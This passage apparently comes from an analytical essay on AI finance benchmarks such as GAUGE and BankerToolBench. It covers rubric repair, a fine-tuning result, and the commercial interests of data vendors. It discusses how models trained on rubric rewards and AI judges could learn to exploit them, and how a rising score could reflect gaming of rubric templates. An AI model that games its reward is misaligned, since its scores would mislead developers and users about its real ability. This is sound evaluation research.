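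*RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in a rubric before training starts, which could be combined with dropout. Repair looks more promising than dropout for catching a plug, because the rubric needs a better test of why the balance sheet balances. An experienced banker could write that test in a few minutes, but only if somebody had thought of the plug beforehand.

### What a model learned from GAUGE

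The other finance experiment used imitation instead of reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues set aside 200 companies for training, none of which appear in the test tasks. They generated attempts at valuing these companies, selected 146 of the attempts, and fine-tuned a model to reproduce them.

| Part of the score | Change after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Valuation | +8.4 points |
| Assumptions | −4.9 points |
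| Overall | −0.8 points (95% interval: −3.6 to +2.0) |

The result shows that a model can improve on one part of a benchmark without doing the whole job better. It leaves open how GAUGE would perform as a reward and whether a model would learn to exploit it, because imitation trains the model only on attempts that somebody has selected. Imitation doesn't lower the probability of bad attempts or let the model search for new ways to score.

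The gains were concentrated in the criteria that compare figures with professional practice. Lu and colleagues saw a similar effect in a simpler experiment, where they gave an agent tables of typical assumptions for each industry, with no figures from the company it had to value. Its marks for valuation judgment rose by 4.0 points, while its mechanical scores stayed the same. Worked examples added only 1.0 point, which could be chance. They conclude that an agent learns from such data which numbers professionals use, but not the judgment behind them.

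Reinforcement learning could make this worse, depending on how the reward treats analysts' disagreement. Suppose four attempts use WACCs of 7.6%, 8.2%, 9.0% and 10.0%, and the reference workbook uses 8%. A criterion that allows half a percentage point either way passes the first two. Training then reinforces them even if the 9.0% attempt has the best reasoning.

A range of 7% to 10.5% avoids that unfairness by passing all four, but since they all get the same mark, the model learns nothing about how to derive a discount rate. The reward for good reasoning has to come from other criteria, such as whether the weights in the WACC match the company's debt schedule. An AI judge marks GAUGE's criterion for this, so the most valuable part of the reward would depend on the kind of marking that training is most likely to exploit.

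### Companies that sell data and publish benchmarks

Mercor and Handshake both publish benchmarks and sell expert-made data to AI developers, and they use the same kind of labour for both. The 172 bankers who built BankerToolBench came from Handshake's own talent network, and 85% of them were analysts or associates. They had to pass a test on banking and spend a day learning to write rubrics. People with that preparation can write training tasks as easily as benchmark tasks.

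Lau and colleagues describe GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 as the first frontier models with public evidence of optimisation for investment banking. They ask developers not to train on BankerToolBench, but say that similar datasets are safe to train on if they leave out confidential deal information.

These companies have a commercial interest in the results. Low scores suggest that models need more expert data, and a successful training test suggests that buying it will help. Handshake AI produced the banking benchmark, the judge, the training test and the study behind the 85% bar. Guzmán and Athalye, two of that study's three authors, also worked on BankerToolBench.

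None of this shows that the results are wrong. Handshake AI has published the tasks, the rubrics and the judge, so outsiders can repeat the main measurements. Mahmoud and colleagues, who also work for a data supplier, reported serious problems with rubric rewards, though their findings suit a company that can sell more complete rubrics. A seller's commercial interest matters most for claims that only the seller has tested, such as the absence of reward hacking.

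Training on rubrics also makes a rising score harder to interpret. If a developer bought separate training tasks written from BankerToolBench's rubric templates, its model would learn what the rubrics reward, down to the tab names and colours. Keeping the benchmark's own tasks secret would not prevent this. The developer could check whether the improvement extends beyond these rubrics by testing the model on another company's benchmark, or by having bankers who have never seen the templates review the model's files.
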